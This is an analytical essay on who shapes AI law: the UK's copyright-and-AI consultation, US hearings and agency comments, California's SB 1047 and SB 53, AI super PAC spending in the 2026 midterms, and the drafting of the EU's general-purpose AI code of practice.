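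Many people outside the creative industries therefore probably share the respondents' basic view that companies should ask permission and pay. The consultation can't show how many do, and these polls don't show which of the four options people would choose after learning, for instance, that developers could go on training abroad. A randomly chosen group could hear such arguments before answering.

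### Roundtables, working groups and the House of Lords

Ministers sought other opinions after the consultation closed. The technology and culture secretaries held three roundtables between July and September 2025 with people from the creative industries, the media, AI companies and universities. In November and December, officials convened four working groups on technical standards, disclosure, licensing and support for creators. The groups had more than 50 members in total. The government listed their fields as music, publishing, film, visual art, video games, collecting societies, research, universities and technology, and did not mention readers or consumers.

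The progress statement does not cover any separate meetings between ministers and companies, so it does little to show who had persuaded the government to prefer an opt-out.

Parliament had more power than any working group because the government needed its votes. While the consultation was open, peers were debating a bill on the use of data. They voted several times to make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they had used, and the House of Commons, where the government had a majority, removed the requirement each time. *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* (Fairhurst, 2026) describes the outcome as a compromise. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 left out the disclosure requirement but made the government publish a report and an economic assessment of all four options, including their effects on individuals and small businesses.

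Wilkins (2026) explains in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* that the Act gave the government nine months, counting from 19 June 2025, to publish both documents. The government published them on 18 March 2026, the last possible day.

Parliamentary committees also took evidence. One panel before the Lords' Communications and Digital Committee's *AI and copyright* (2025) inquiry consisted of the Copyright Licensing Agency, a society that represents visual artists, and the composer Ed Newton-Rex, a prominent campaigner for licences. Small developers got a hearing elsewhere. Another UK Parliament transcript records the start-ups' argument that they most needed computing power and large-scale access to data.

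### What the assessment could not estimate

The UK Government's economic assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives only the likely direction of the options' effects. It does not estimate any option's costs or benefits in pounds, and it does not recommend an option.

| Option | Creators and owners | AI developers and users |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The market for licences would probably grow | Training large general models in Britain would remain hard, and the law might hold back other uses |
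| Licences in all cases | Income from licences might rise | Some foreign companies might delay their models in Britain or withdraw them |
| Broad exception | Less reason to invest in new works | The most helpful option for AI companies |
| Exception with an opt-out | Uncertain, depending on how many owners opted out and how well it worked | Better than now, but less attractive than a broad exception |

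The document also gives figures for the size of each industry. The creative industries added £146 billion to the economy in 2024, and AI companies added about £12 billion. These figures are a poor guide to which industry Britain should protect, because they measure whole industries rather than how much a change in copyright would add or remove. The two groups also overlap, since £62 billion of the £146 billion came from software and computer services, which include many AI companies. American senators made the mistake of relying on a whole-industry figure in 1996, when they cited $40 billion of exports. British officials avoided it by not giving a total.

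The Cambridge economists who advised Gowers made a rough estimate from poor data. That approach would have been much less useful for AI because officials could not even be sure whether a given reform would help or harm the country. If American judges rule that training is fair use, developers will have little reason to move to Britain, regardless of British law. If they rule against the companies, a British exception could attract training and reduce what copyright owners earn from licences in several countries. Officials knew of no company training one of the most advanced general models in a British data centre.

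They had better reason to think that British law affects smaller developers. Many British start-ups take a model from abroad and fine-tune it, training it further on specialised material such as court judgments for a legal research tool. *From Turing to Tomorrow* points out that copyright restricts this too, though a company can do the work in another country and bring the finished model home. A large company can easily pay for lawyers and computers abroad, but a firm of six people may not be able to.

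### The government drops its plan

In December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told Parliament that there was "no clear consensus", the radio station LBC reported. In March 2026 the government announced that the exception with an opt-out was no longer its preferred option. It cited the strong views in the consultation, the gaps in the evidence, and how quickly AI and foreign law were changing.

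The government also did not adopt the option that 81% of respondents wanted, which was to require licences in all cases. Some of its supporters were copyright owners who wanted British rules to apply to models trained abroad. Officials feared that foreign companies would respond by withdrawing products that British people and businesses already used every day. They also declined to require disclosure for the time being, and promised to develop best practice with the industries instead. Creators had stopped a change they feared, but for now the law stays as it is, which is the option that 10% of respondents chose.

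Little has happened since. Phelan petitioned Parliament, in *Protect creators' rights*, for a legal duty to disclose training data. The petition collected more than 10,000 signatures, enough to oblige the government to reply. The government answered on 27 August 2026 that it was still considering what part disclosure should play, and that it would not change copyright law unless it was confident the change would work. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and digital matters, wrote to a minister to ask who was now responsible for the subject (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked about a consultation on digital copies of people's voices and faces, originally due that summer, and about the promised review of how creators can control their work online.

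The prime minister by then was Andy Burnham, who as culture secretary in 2008 had made the moral case for paying performers throughout their lives. Keeley (2026) appealed to him on behalf of musicians in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in November 2026, and its ruling on imported models may matter more to creators than anything ministers have yet promised.

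### A correction, or a victory for one industry?

Newton-Rex told the music trade publication CMU (2025) that the government's plan would "hand people's work to tech companies for free", and that the consultation's message could not be clearer. On this view, ministers had made a policy for technology firms, and the open consultation corrected it.

Ministers learned about practical problems with the opt-out from the consultation. A template letter said that small creators were the least likely to opt out and the most exposed to competition from AI, and the Creators' Rights Alliance called opting out "impossible" for people with large numbers of works. These objections came from people who would have had to use the system, and they deserved an answer however few people sent them. It is harder to show that the original policy was made for technology firms. Google supported a modified version,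 but OpenAI and Anthropic wanted broader freedom to train, and some supporters described the opt-out as a compromise. The policy would have moved the law in the companies' favour, but, as Carpenter and Moss insist, that is not enough to establish capture.

The consultation was only part of the reason for the outcome. Peers obtained the assessment in which officials had to admit how little they knew. Without evidence that a reform would attract investment, a minister had less reason to fight the country's musicians over it.

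The rival reading is that one concentrated interest defeated another while everyone else went largely unheard. Much of the process fits this reading. Olson would have expected thousands of illustrators and novelists to leave the campaigning to others, but they belong to unions and collecting societies that exist for other reasons, and a template lets them respond in a few minutes. They also had allies in Parliament. Keeley chaired the Lords committee that was investigating the subject. Dinenage said in ALCS's *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026) that she had always wanted "standing up for and championing" the creative industries to be a central part of her committee's role. Large companies and trade associations spoke for the technology industry. The Institute for the Future of Work complained that the government had set the two industries against each other, when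 many creators use AI themselves and simply want companies to ask permission and pay.

Researchers and small developers did respond, however, and officials described their arguments at some length. *Copyright and AI* (Kretschmer, Meletti and colleagues, 2025), the response from CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, proposed letting developers do research freely and requiring licences and disclosure once they put a product on the market. Martin Kretschmer had drafted the academics' 2008 protest against longer copyright in recordings. The BioIndustry Association, three-quarters of whose members are small or medium-sized firms, wanted the right to analyse papers by computer once it had lawful access to them. Libraries asked for a wider exception for research. Academics did not all agree, and the response from BRAID (2025) included a warning that the opt-out would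 risk livelihoods for the sake of an industry whose growth was uncertain.

Officials took from such responses the idea of a narrower exception, for science and research or for purposes such as finding harmful material online. It would let a laboratory search thousands of papers for a new drug but would not let a company build a song generator. This was the most popular alternative to the four options, and it would do much less harm to musicians and novelists than the government's original plan. The government has listened to the researchers, but it has only promised to consider the exception and has not changed the law.

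Ordinary readers had the weakest voice, and what they would have asked for is less obvious than it was in 1998. Extending copyright in old novels cost readers money and gave authors almost no reason to write more. Payment for training would reach living authors now and might help them keep writing, although the Creators' Rights Alliance expected most individuals to receive very little. Readers also use AI models, and might lose access to some if Britain required licences for training done abroad. Few readers wrote in to say so, but officials raised the objection for them, and it was a main reason for rejecting the option that four-fifths of respondents had chosen.

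## Who informs American AI legislation

Britain's government asked everyone the same questions at once. In the United States, people who want to influence AI law can testify before Congress, write to a federal agency, lobby a state legislature or pay for election advertisements. AI companies are prominent in all four but have had much more success in some than in others.

### Hearings and closed forums

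Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, six months after his company released ChatGPT. The hearing was the first of six on AI oversight that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all 15 hours of testimony and wrote that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", although her own list of the 21 witnesses is more mixed.

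| Background | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology companies | 8 |
| A past or partial connection with technology companies | 5 |
| Universities, with no such connection listed | 4 |
| News and broadcasting | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

Technology executives were the largest group of witnesses, but they were less than half of the total. Five other witnesses had a looser connection to the industry, and some of them were critics, such as Helen Toner, who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman when she was a director of OpenAI. Nobody testified for a consumer organisation or a trade union. The Senate's 1995 copyright hearing had no consumer group either.

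Leach mainly studied how ideas spread from companies to senators. She grouped the witnesses' statements by theme and found three beliefs that executives kept repeating: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American companies must stay ahead of China to protect American values. She argues that senators took up all three and often dropped the caveats. For example, Altman said that OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help cure cancer, but that its current systems could not do it. At the next hearing, Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, mentioned curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

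That is a good example of a lost caveat, but some of the other examples do not show who influenced whom. Leach quotes both an executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and Senator Cory Booker saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Booker said it in May 2023, four months before the executive testified. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed a letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Such ideas appeared widely in newspapers in 2023, so a senator could have picked them up without a hearing.

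Executives disagreed about what Congress should do. IBM's witness wanted rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself, while OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an agency to license the most powerful models. Licensing would have restricted OpenAI but also hindered smaller rivals, so Altman's support is consistent with either public spirit or self-interest. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought a pause in AI development was unrealistic, but in September 2023 he and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed a licensing system. Congress did not act on the proposal.

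In the same autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's majority leader, and three colleagues held nine closed meetings on AI, which they called Insight Forums. More than 150 guests attended. About half of the 22 guests at the first meeting were current or former leaders of technology companies, including Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The others included union leaders, civil rights campaigners, a few researchers and Charles Rivkin, who held Jack Valenti's old job at the film studios' association.

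The forums thus included unions and civil rights groups, which Blumenthal's hearings had not. But there was no public transcript, and outsiders could read only the guests' written statements. In May 2024 the four senators published a plan that called for at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI research and left most questions of regulation to the Senate's committees. Companies and universities could both be pleased with the plan, but without a record of the discussions, outsiders cannot tell whose arguments led to it.

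### What businesses write to agencies

Congress often leaves the details of a law to a federal agency. The agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment, and the agency must consider the comments before it decides. Agencies also invite comments before proposing anything. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected the responses to 40 such invitations on AI from ten agencies and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. They were looking for signs of what legal scholars call information capture, in which companies gain control of a regulator's decisions by supplying more technical material than anyone else can.

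Longer comments cite more, so the researchers compared comments of equal length. The figures below apply their estimates to a comment of typical length.

| Who wrote the comment | Expected number of sources cited |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 |
| Universities | 9.6 |

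Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did, so part of the industry's evidence reaches agencies through them. The researchers had also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, but found no reliable difference. More than half of the 779 commenters examined for self-citation cited themselves at least once, and 38 organisations of various kinds accounted for 55% of these citations.

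Tran and colleagues found little sign of companies capturing agencies through comments alone. That conclusion is fair, but counting citations misses what a company knows and has never published. For example, a developer that describes its own test results may cite nobody. The researchers also had no data on whether the comments changed any rule, because many of the agencies had not yet made one.

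Most people who wrote to the agencies are missing from the comparison. The 40 invitations drew 13,698 comments, and the researchers dropped 10,452 that were under two pages long. About 80% of the dropped comments came from individuals. The researchers also removed copies of campaign letters, such as one in which "an everyday American" says that AI companies took his or her work without consent. In one copy the writer is an animation artist, and in another the owner of a small business. That left 2,664 comments. Removing the others made sense in a study of citations because short letters from individuals rarely cite sources, but such letters can still tell an agency what their writers think is fair.

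In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules with the final texts. Agencies appeared to change their rules to suit businesses but not anyone else. None of the rules concerned AI. They also drew only about 50 comments each, so businesses faced less competition for the agencies' attention than they would on a well-known subject.

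The two studies can both be right. An agency may give way to a company because it fears a lawsuit, or because only the company knows what a rule would cost to follow, and neither reason depends on a long list of references. More recent work suggests that comments have less influence in general. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text. Love thinks agencies cite comments largely to protect themselves in court.

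If companies influence AI policy, then, they probably do much of it elsewhere. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) and asked how the industry tries to influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems lawmakers work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned funding and steering academic research, and nine mentioned controlling information. The experts worried most that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none. These findings are impressions, and some of the experts compete with the companies for lawmakers' attention. The interviews could not measure how well any of the methods work.

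### California tries twice

California legislators wrote two bills on the same subject within two years, and the second became law. Comparing them gives a better idea of whose advice counted than any of the federal examples does.

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the first, SB 1047, in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation focused on catastrophic risks. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as a biological attack planned with the model's help. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to such a disaster.

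Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, sent Wiener proposed changes in July 2024. It asked him to drop a new state agency to oversee developers and to stop the attorney general from seeking penalties before any harm had occurred. Wiener made both changes and others in August, and publicly acknowledged that several had come from Anthropic. The company then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, as did many investors and several Democrats in Congress. The legislature passed the bill by large margins, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

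In his veto message Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people would use the models. On the same day he announced that three experts would advise him: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's supreme court who led a foreign-policy institute. They were well qualified, but Li was not a neutral choice. She had publicly opposed the bill, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, another opponent, had invested in her start-up.

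The experts published a draft in March 2025, invited comments, and finished the report in June. They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report dangerous incidents, that the law protect employees who raise concerns, and that outsiders be able to check companies' claims. Three weeks later Wiener added disclosure and reporting duties to his new bill, SB 53, and credited the report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

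| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | Whose advice fits the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New state agency for AI developers | In the first version, dropped in August 2024 | None | Anthropic |
| Liability for failing to take reasonable care | Yes | No | OpenAI, Google, Meta and investors |
| Published safety plans | Yes | Yes, from the largest developers | The expert group |
| Reports of dangerous incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The expert group, on having reports at all |
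| Protection for employees who raise concerns | Yes | Yes | The expert group |
| Yearly outside audits | From 2026 | In the July draft, dropped in September 2025 | The companies, against the drift of the experts' advice |

The last column compares outcomes with advice, but a match does not prove that the advice caused the outcome. The evidence that it did is strongest for the August 2024 changes, because Wiener said where they came from, and for the disclosure duties, because he added them soon after the experts reported.

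Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 doesn't explain the law he later signed very well. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the biggest models, yet the new law also covers only models trained with a very large amount of computing, and its strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The new law dropped the parts of SB 1047 that developers disliked most. Either the experts persuaded him that size was a tolerable test, or the companies' objections had mattered more to him than he suggested in his veto message.

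The experts' influence also had a limit. The large developers could accept disclosure, and most of them already published some kind of safety plan. The recommendation for outside audits, which would have cost them more and given them less control, did not become law. Even so, California now receives safety plans and incident reports that no state could demand before. Carpenter and Moss would at most call this weak capture, since the public still gains from the law.

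### One national rulebook

After failing to stop some state laws, part of the industry asked Congress to override them. Its argument has some force, because a company that sells one model across the country may have to satisfy fifty legislatures, which a start-up can afford much less easily than Google can. Opponents reply that overriding the state laws before Congress writes a national rule would leave nothing in their place.

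OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 648 companies that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Andreessen Horowitz favoured the idea, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against it in the *New York Times*.

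The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. State attorneys general of both parties and groups that campaign for children's safety online had protested against it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, first negotiated a shorter ban and then abandoned it. Her state had recently passed a law to protect singers from AI imitations of their voices, and Nashville's musicians did not want to lose that law. Songwriters had helped to lengthen copyright in 1998, and in 2025 musicians were again among the few people outside the technology business organised well enough to be heard on a technical clause.

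Supporters of overriding state AI laws tried to attach the measure to a defence bill later that year and failed again. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the companies that wanted one national rule still needed Congress to pass it, and some of their leaders set out to change who sat in Congress.

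### The 2026 elections

A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate its spending with a candidate. The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard. According to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the network's aim as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

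A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. This condition restricts the nonprofit less than it seems to if Anthropic's money frees other donations for campaigning.

Most spending by AI super PACs in 2026 came from groups favouring stricter rules, although people often assume that AI money in politics opposes regulation. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts the total at $72.3 million up to 6 November, with $44.4 million from groups favouring stricter rules and $27.9 million from those favouring lighter ones. Sataua, using a different tracker, gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. Both totals are well below the $180 million or more that AI companies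 and their leading figures had given to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Some of the difference was unspent, and super PACs on both sides also took part in state elections, as Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat him, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future had punished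 an author of a law it disliked, but it had not gained a congressman likely to oppose such laws.

Both networks became more cautious after that. A week before the November vote, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sataua reported the results of some of the closer races.

| Contest | Spending by AI super PACs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 12th district (primary) | $8.1 million against Bores by Leading the Future; about $15 million for him by Public First | Bores lost |
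| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham by two super PACs, one of them part of Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| Florida, 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz by Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer by Public First | Moskowitz won |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint by Leading the Future | Flint lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts by Public First | Ricketts won |

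Graham's opponent used the money against her by calling her "Data Center Darline". Data centres, which house the computers that run AI models, use a lot of electricity, and voters voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures about them. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, two groups that favour stricter AI law, opposed 11 candidates between them, and all 11 lost. This is little evidence that voters chose stricter AI law unless we know how many of the 11 would have lost anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how misleading such figures can be. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC boasted of a 92% success rate, but it had backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and in only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

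Democrats also won control of Congress that year, as Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and most Republicans backed by an AI network lost, whichever network it was. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Yet Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) acknowledge in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more voters named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living, and that AI's effect on the results is unclear. They write for the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm had sponsored SB 1047, so they had good reason to claim a victory.

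Olson's theory also suggests that a town's ballot vote against a data centre is weak evidence of what its residents would want in a law like SB 53. People who live beside a planned data centre have a concentrated interest in it, because they will hear the noise and may pay more for power, while the public's interest in a rule about testing advanced models is diffuse.

The spending may have influenced legislators in ways that election results do not show. White thinks that much of the crypto industry's power over Congress came from members' fear of what it might spend against them. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores may hesitate to sponsor the next AI bill, even though the winner held similar views. The November defeats probably weakened that fear. New York, meanwhile, has opened registration for developers under the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The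 Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

### What the companies know

AI companies' best argument for a large say in AI law is that they know things the government does not. A developer knows how its model behaved in tests before release, what another month of testing would cost, and which safeguards users keep getting around. Before 2026, no American statute required developers to publish any of this.

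Dickinson makes a broader version of the argument, borrowed from the economist Friedrich Hayek. The knowledge needed to write detailed rules is scattered among many people and changes quickly, so legislators end up guessing where a technology is going. Agencies are slow to correct those guesses because changing a federal rule takes many steps. SB 1047 offers some support for the argument. An early version of the bill would have made developers certify compliance with its safety requirements under penalty of perjury, when nobody could reliably predict what a new model would do. Developers objected, and Wiener replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one. He might not have seen the problem if he had listened only to the bill's sponsors.

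The people who know most about the cost of a rule also gain by exaggerating it. OpenAI told Wiener that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He had no good way to check that, and because the bill was vetoed, nobody will find out whether it was true. If Tran and colleagues are right, businesses cite few sources in their written comments, so the comments do little to make such claims easier to check. Even when lawmakers know the size of a risk, they still have to decide how much of it the public should accept.

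Disagreement between companies helps legislators a little. When Anthropic said that the amended bill would do more good than harm and OpenAI said that it would do serious damage, a legislator could at least ask each to answer the other. But Anthropic had its own interest in the bill. It had already published a safety plan, so a law requiring its rivals to do the same would burden it less than them. On some questions, the developers agree. In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted broader freedom to train on copyrighted works than the government had proposed, and a minister who heard only from them would have learned very little about the case against that freedom.

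Lawmakers can also learn what companies know without asking them to help write the rules. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they test for catastrophic risks, fines them for misleading statements about those risks, and protects employees who report that a company's practice differs from what it published. A legislature that later wants stricter rules can start from those documents instead of from testimony. But the audit requirement was dropped from the bill in September 2025, so California still has to rely mostly on the companies' own accounts unless an employee comes forward.

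## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

California's legislators took advice on SB 53 but wrote the text themselves. The European Union left much of the detail of its AI law to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in consultation with AI companies, authors' groups, campaigners and academics. The code is for companies that make general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT.

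The AI Act, which the Union adopted in 2024, requires these companies to have a policy for obeying copyright law. Those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers that come with the models' unusual abilities. The Act doesn't specify how they should do this, and the code sets out the steps. A company that signs can show that it meets the Act by following the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* presents this as the option with less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must prove in some other way that it meets them. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies.

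### The expert group of 2018

The Commission had brought companies and their critics together before. In June 2018 it appointed 52 experts to write voluntary ethics guidelines for AI and then recommend policies. One of them, the University of Mainz philosopher Thomas Metzinger, gave a breakdown of the group in *AI at the service of society* (2019), his slides for a European Parliament event. He counted 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers among the 52. The journalists Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 26 industry members by including lobbying associations. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also counted 26 business members, but only six from civil society, and reported that the Commission had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer companies.

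Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of proposing "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held several workshops and produced a list that included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated face recognition and AI systems that conceal that they are AI. According to EUobserver, the group's chair, former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, told Metzinger to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger says that industry members threatened to leave if the word stayed. The guidelines of April 2019 listed "critical concerns" instead.

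Metzinger called this ethics washing, meaning holding ethical debates to delay or replace regulation. But he also called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, in an op-ed quoted in Haggstrom's *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, defended the process in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. She wrote that the group had to adopt its documents by consensus, so no set of members could impose its views on the rest. Any member could have published a dissent, and none did. She added that members often did not divide by sector on the most controversial points, such as whether to discuss machines as capable as people. Klöver and Fanta's reporting supports her on that point. They found that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened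 to withdraw unless a section on long-term risks was removed. Floridi's laboratory at Oxford had money from Google and Microsoft, though he told EUobserver that his funders had no influence on his work.

Smuha's defence answers only part of the complaint. Under a consensus rule, industry could not write the guidelines alone, but any member prepared to walk out could have a passage removed. A threat to leave was more serious when it came from a company, because voluntary guidelines for AI developers are of little use if the developers reject them. The lack of dissents doesn't show that members were content, since Metzinger signed despite his objections.

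In *A human centric approach to AI*, by contrast, Gry Hasselbalch, another member of the group, described the negotiation as a success and argued that citizen scoring and autonomous weapons needed laws, not guidelines. The group came to hold much the same view. In its policy recommendations of June 2019, it opposed mass surveillance, lethal weapons and the rating of citizens, as Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reported, and asked the Commission to consider binding rules. The AI Act later banned social scoring, restricted police use of live face recognition in public places, and required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. It does not cover military uses. Companies may have hoped that guidelines would take the place of a law. They did not, but companies gained several years without one.

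### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

When work on the code began in September 2024, the AI Act was already in force and the companies could no longer hope to avoid binding duties. The AI Office, a new unit of the European Commission, chose 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. They started from a consultation with nearly 430 submissions. About 1,000 people and organisations took part in the drafting and, according to the Commission, could comment during meetings or in writing within two weeks. The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025. They delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

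In the American copyright bargaining of the 1960s, the interested parties wrote much of the law themselves. But in Brussels the experts controlled the text and everyone else had to persuade them, which some participants had better opportunities to do than others.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, found that the chairs held separate workshops for companies that make the models. The guests reportedly included about thirty companies, 15 of them American. The other 350 or so organisations attended large online meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance and vote on one another's, and officials normally took the top ten. The Commission had described the meetings as open to comments, but participants could not unmute themselves or submit comments during them. Nicole Pfister Fetz of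 the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant recalled officials saying that only minor changes were still possible.

Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that the other participants heavily outweighed developers. They did outnumber developers, but the experts were not deciding by vote, and an hour of their attention gave a developer more influence than a place among a thousand listeners. Jimmy Farrell, of the think tank Pour Demain, thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act had not obliged the Commission to include civil society. Separate workshops also had a practical justification, because the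 experts needed to learn which tests a developer could run. The missing minutes are harder to excuse. Sources told the investigators that the other participants never received any from the workshops, despite a commitment to share them.

The Commission had also hired three outside organisations to support the drafting, all with business ties to companies that make AI models. Microsoft, for example, gave the consultancy Wavestone a partner award in 2024. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Insiders said that the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. When there are hundreds of comments, the person who summarises them can influence which ones the drafters notice, though this is a smaller role than writing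 the code.

### What changed between drafts

The table follows three provisions. The descriptions of the second and third drafts come from Corporate Europe Observatory.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that companies must assess | Optional in most cases | Companies must consider it, and assess it if they find it systemic |
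| Training data collected by somebody else | Companies must check it for copyright problems | "Reasonable efforts" to get adequate information | No measure |
| Output that infringes copyright | A ban on infringing uses of the model | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Safeguards against it, and a ban in the terms of use |

Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that assessing the risk of discrimination become optional, and the third draft made the change. A group of current and former members of the European Parliament protested that the drafters were reinterpreting a law Parliament had agreed. They called this a "dangerous, undemocratic move", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

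The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that they caused the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. A much older model can discriminate when it sorts job applications, so discrimination arguably does not qualify. The chairs of the safety chapter seem to have read the law this way, since their closing statement urged the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the most advanced models. The digital rights group CDT thought this reading too narrow, and its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed to the Act's preamble, which gives discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of systemic risk.

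The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that every signatory with an advanced model must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large cyber-attacks, and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also list other possible risks, using examples that include discrimination and privacy, and decide which are systemic. The critics recovered part of what they had lost in March, but companies still make the first judgement about which of these other risks are systemic, which was one of the critics' main objections.

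Copyright was the most contentious subject. Business Europe, an employers' federation, called it the "make or break" chapter. European law already allowed commercial data mining unless the copyright owner had objected, an approach that Britain considered and dropped. The argument in Brussels was therefore about how much care a developer must take. Google and Microsoft complained that the second draft would make them prove their innocence. Authors replied that they could not prove infringement because they could not find out which books a company had used. They wanted companies to list the titles, which the code does not require.

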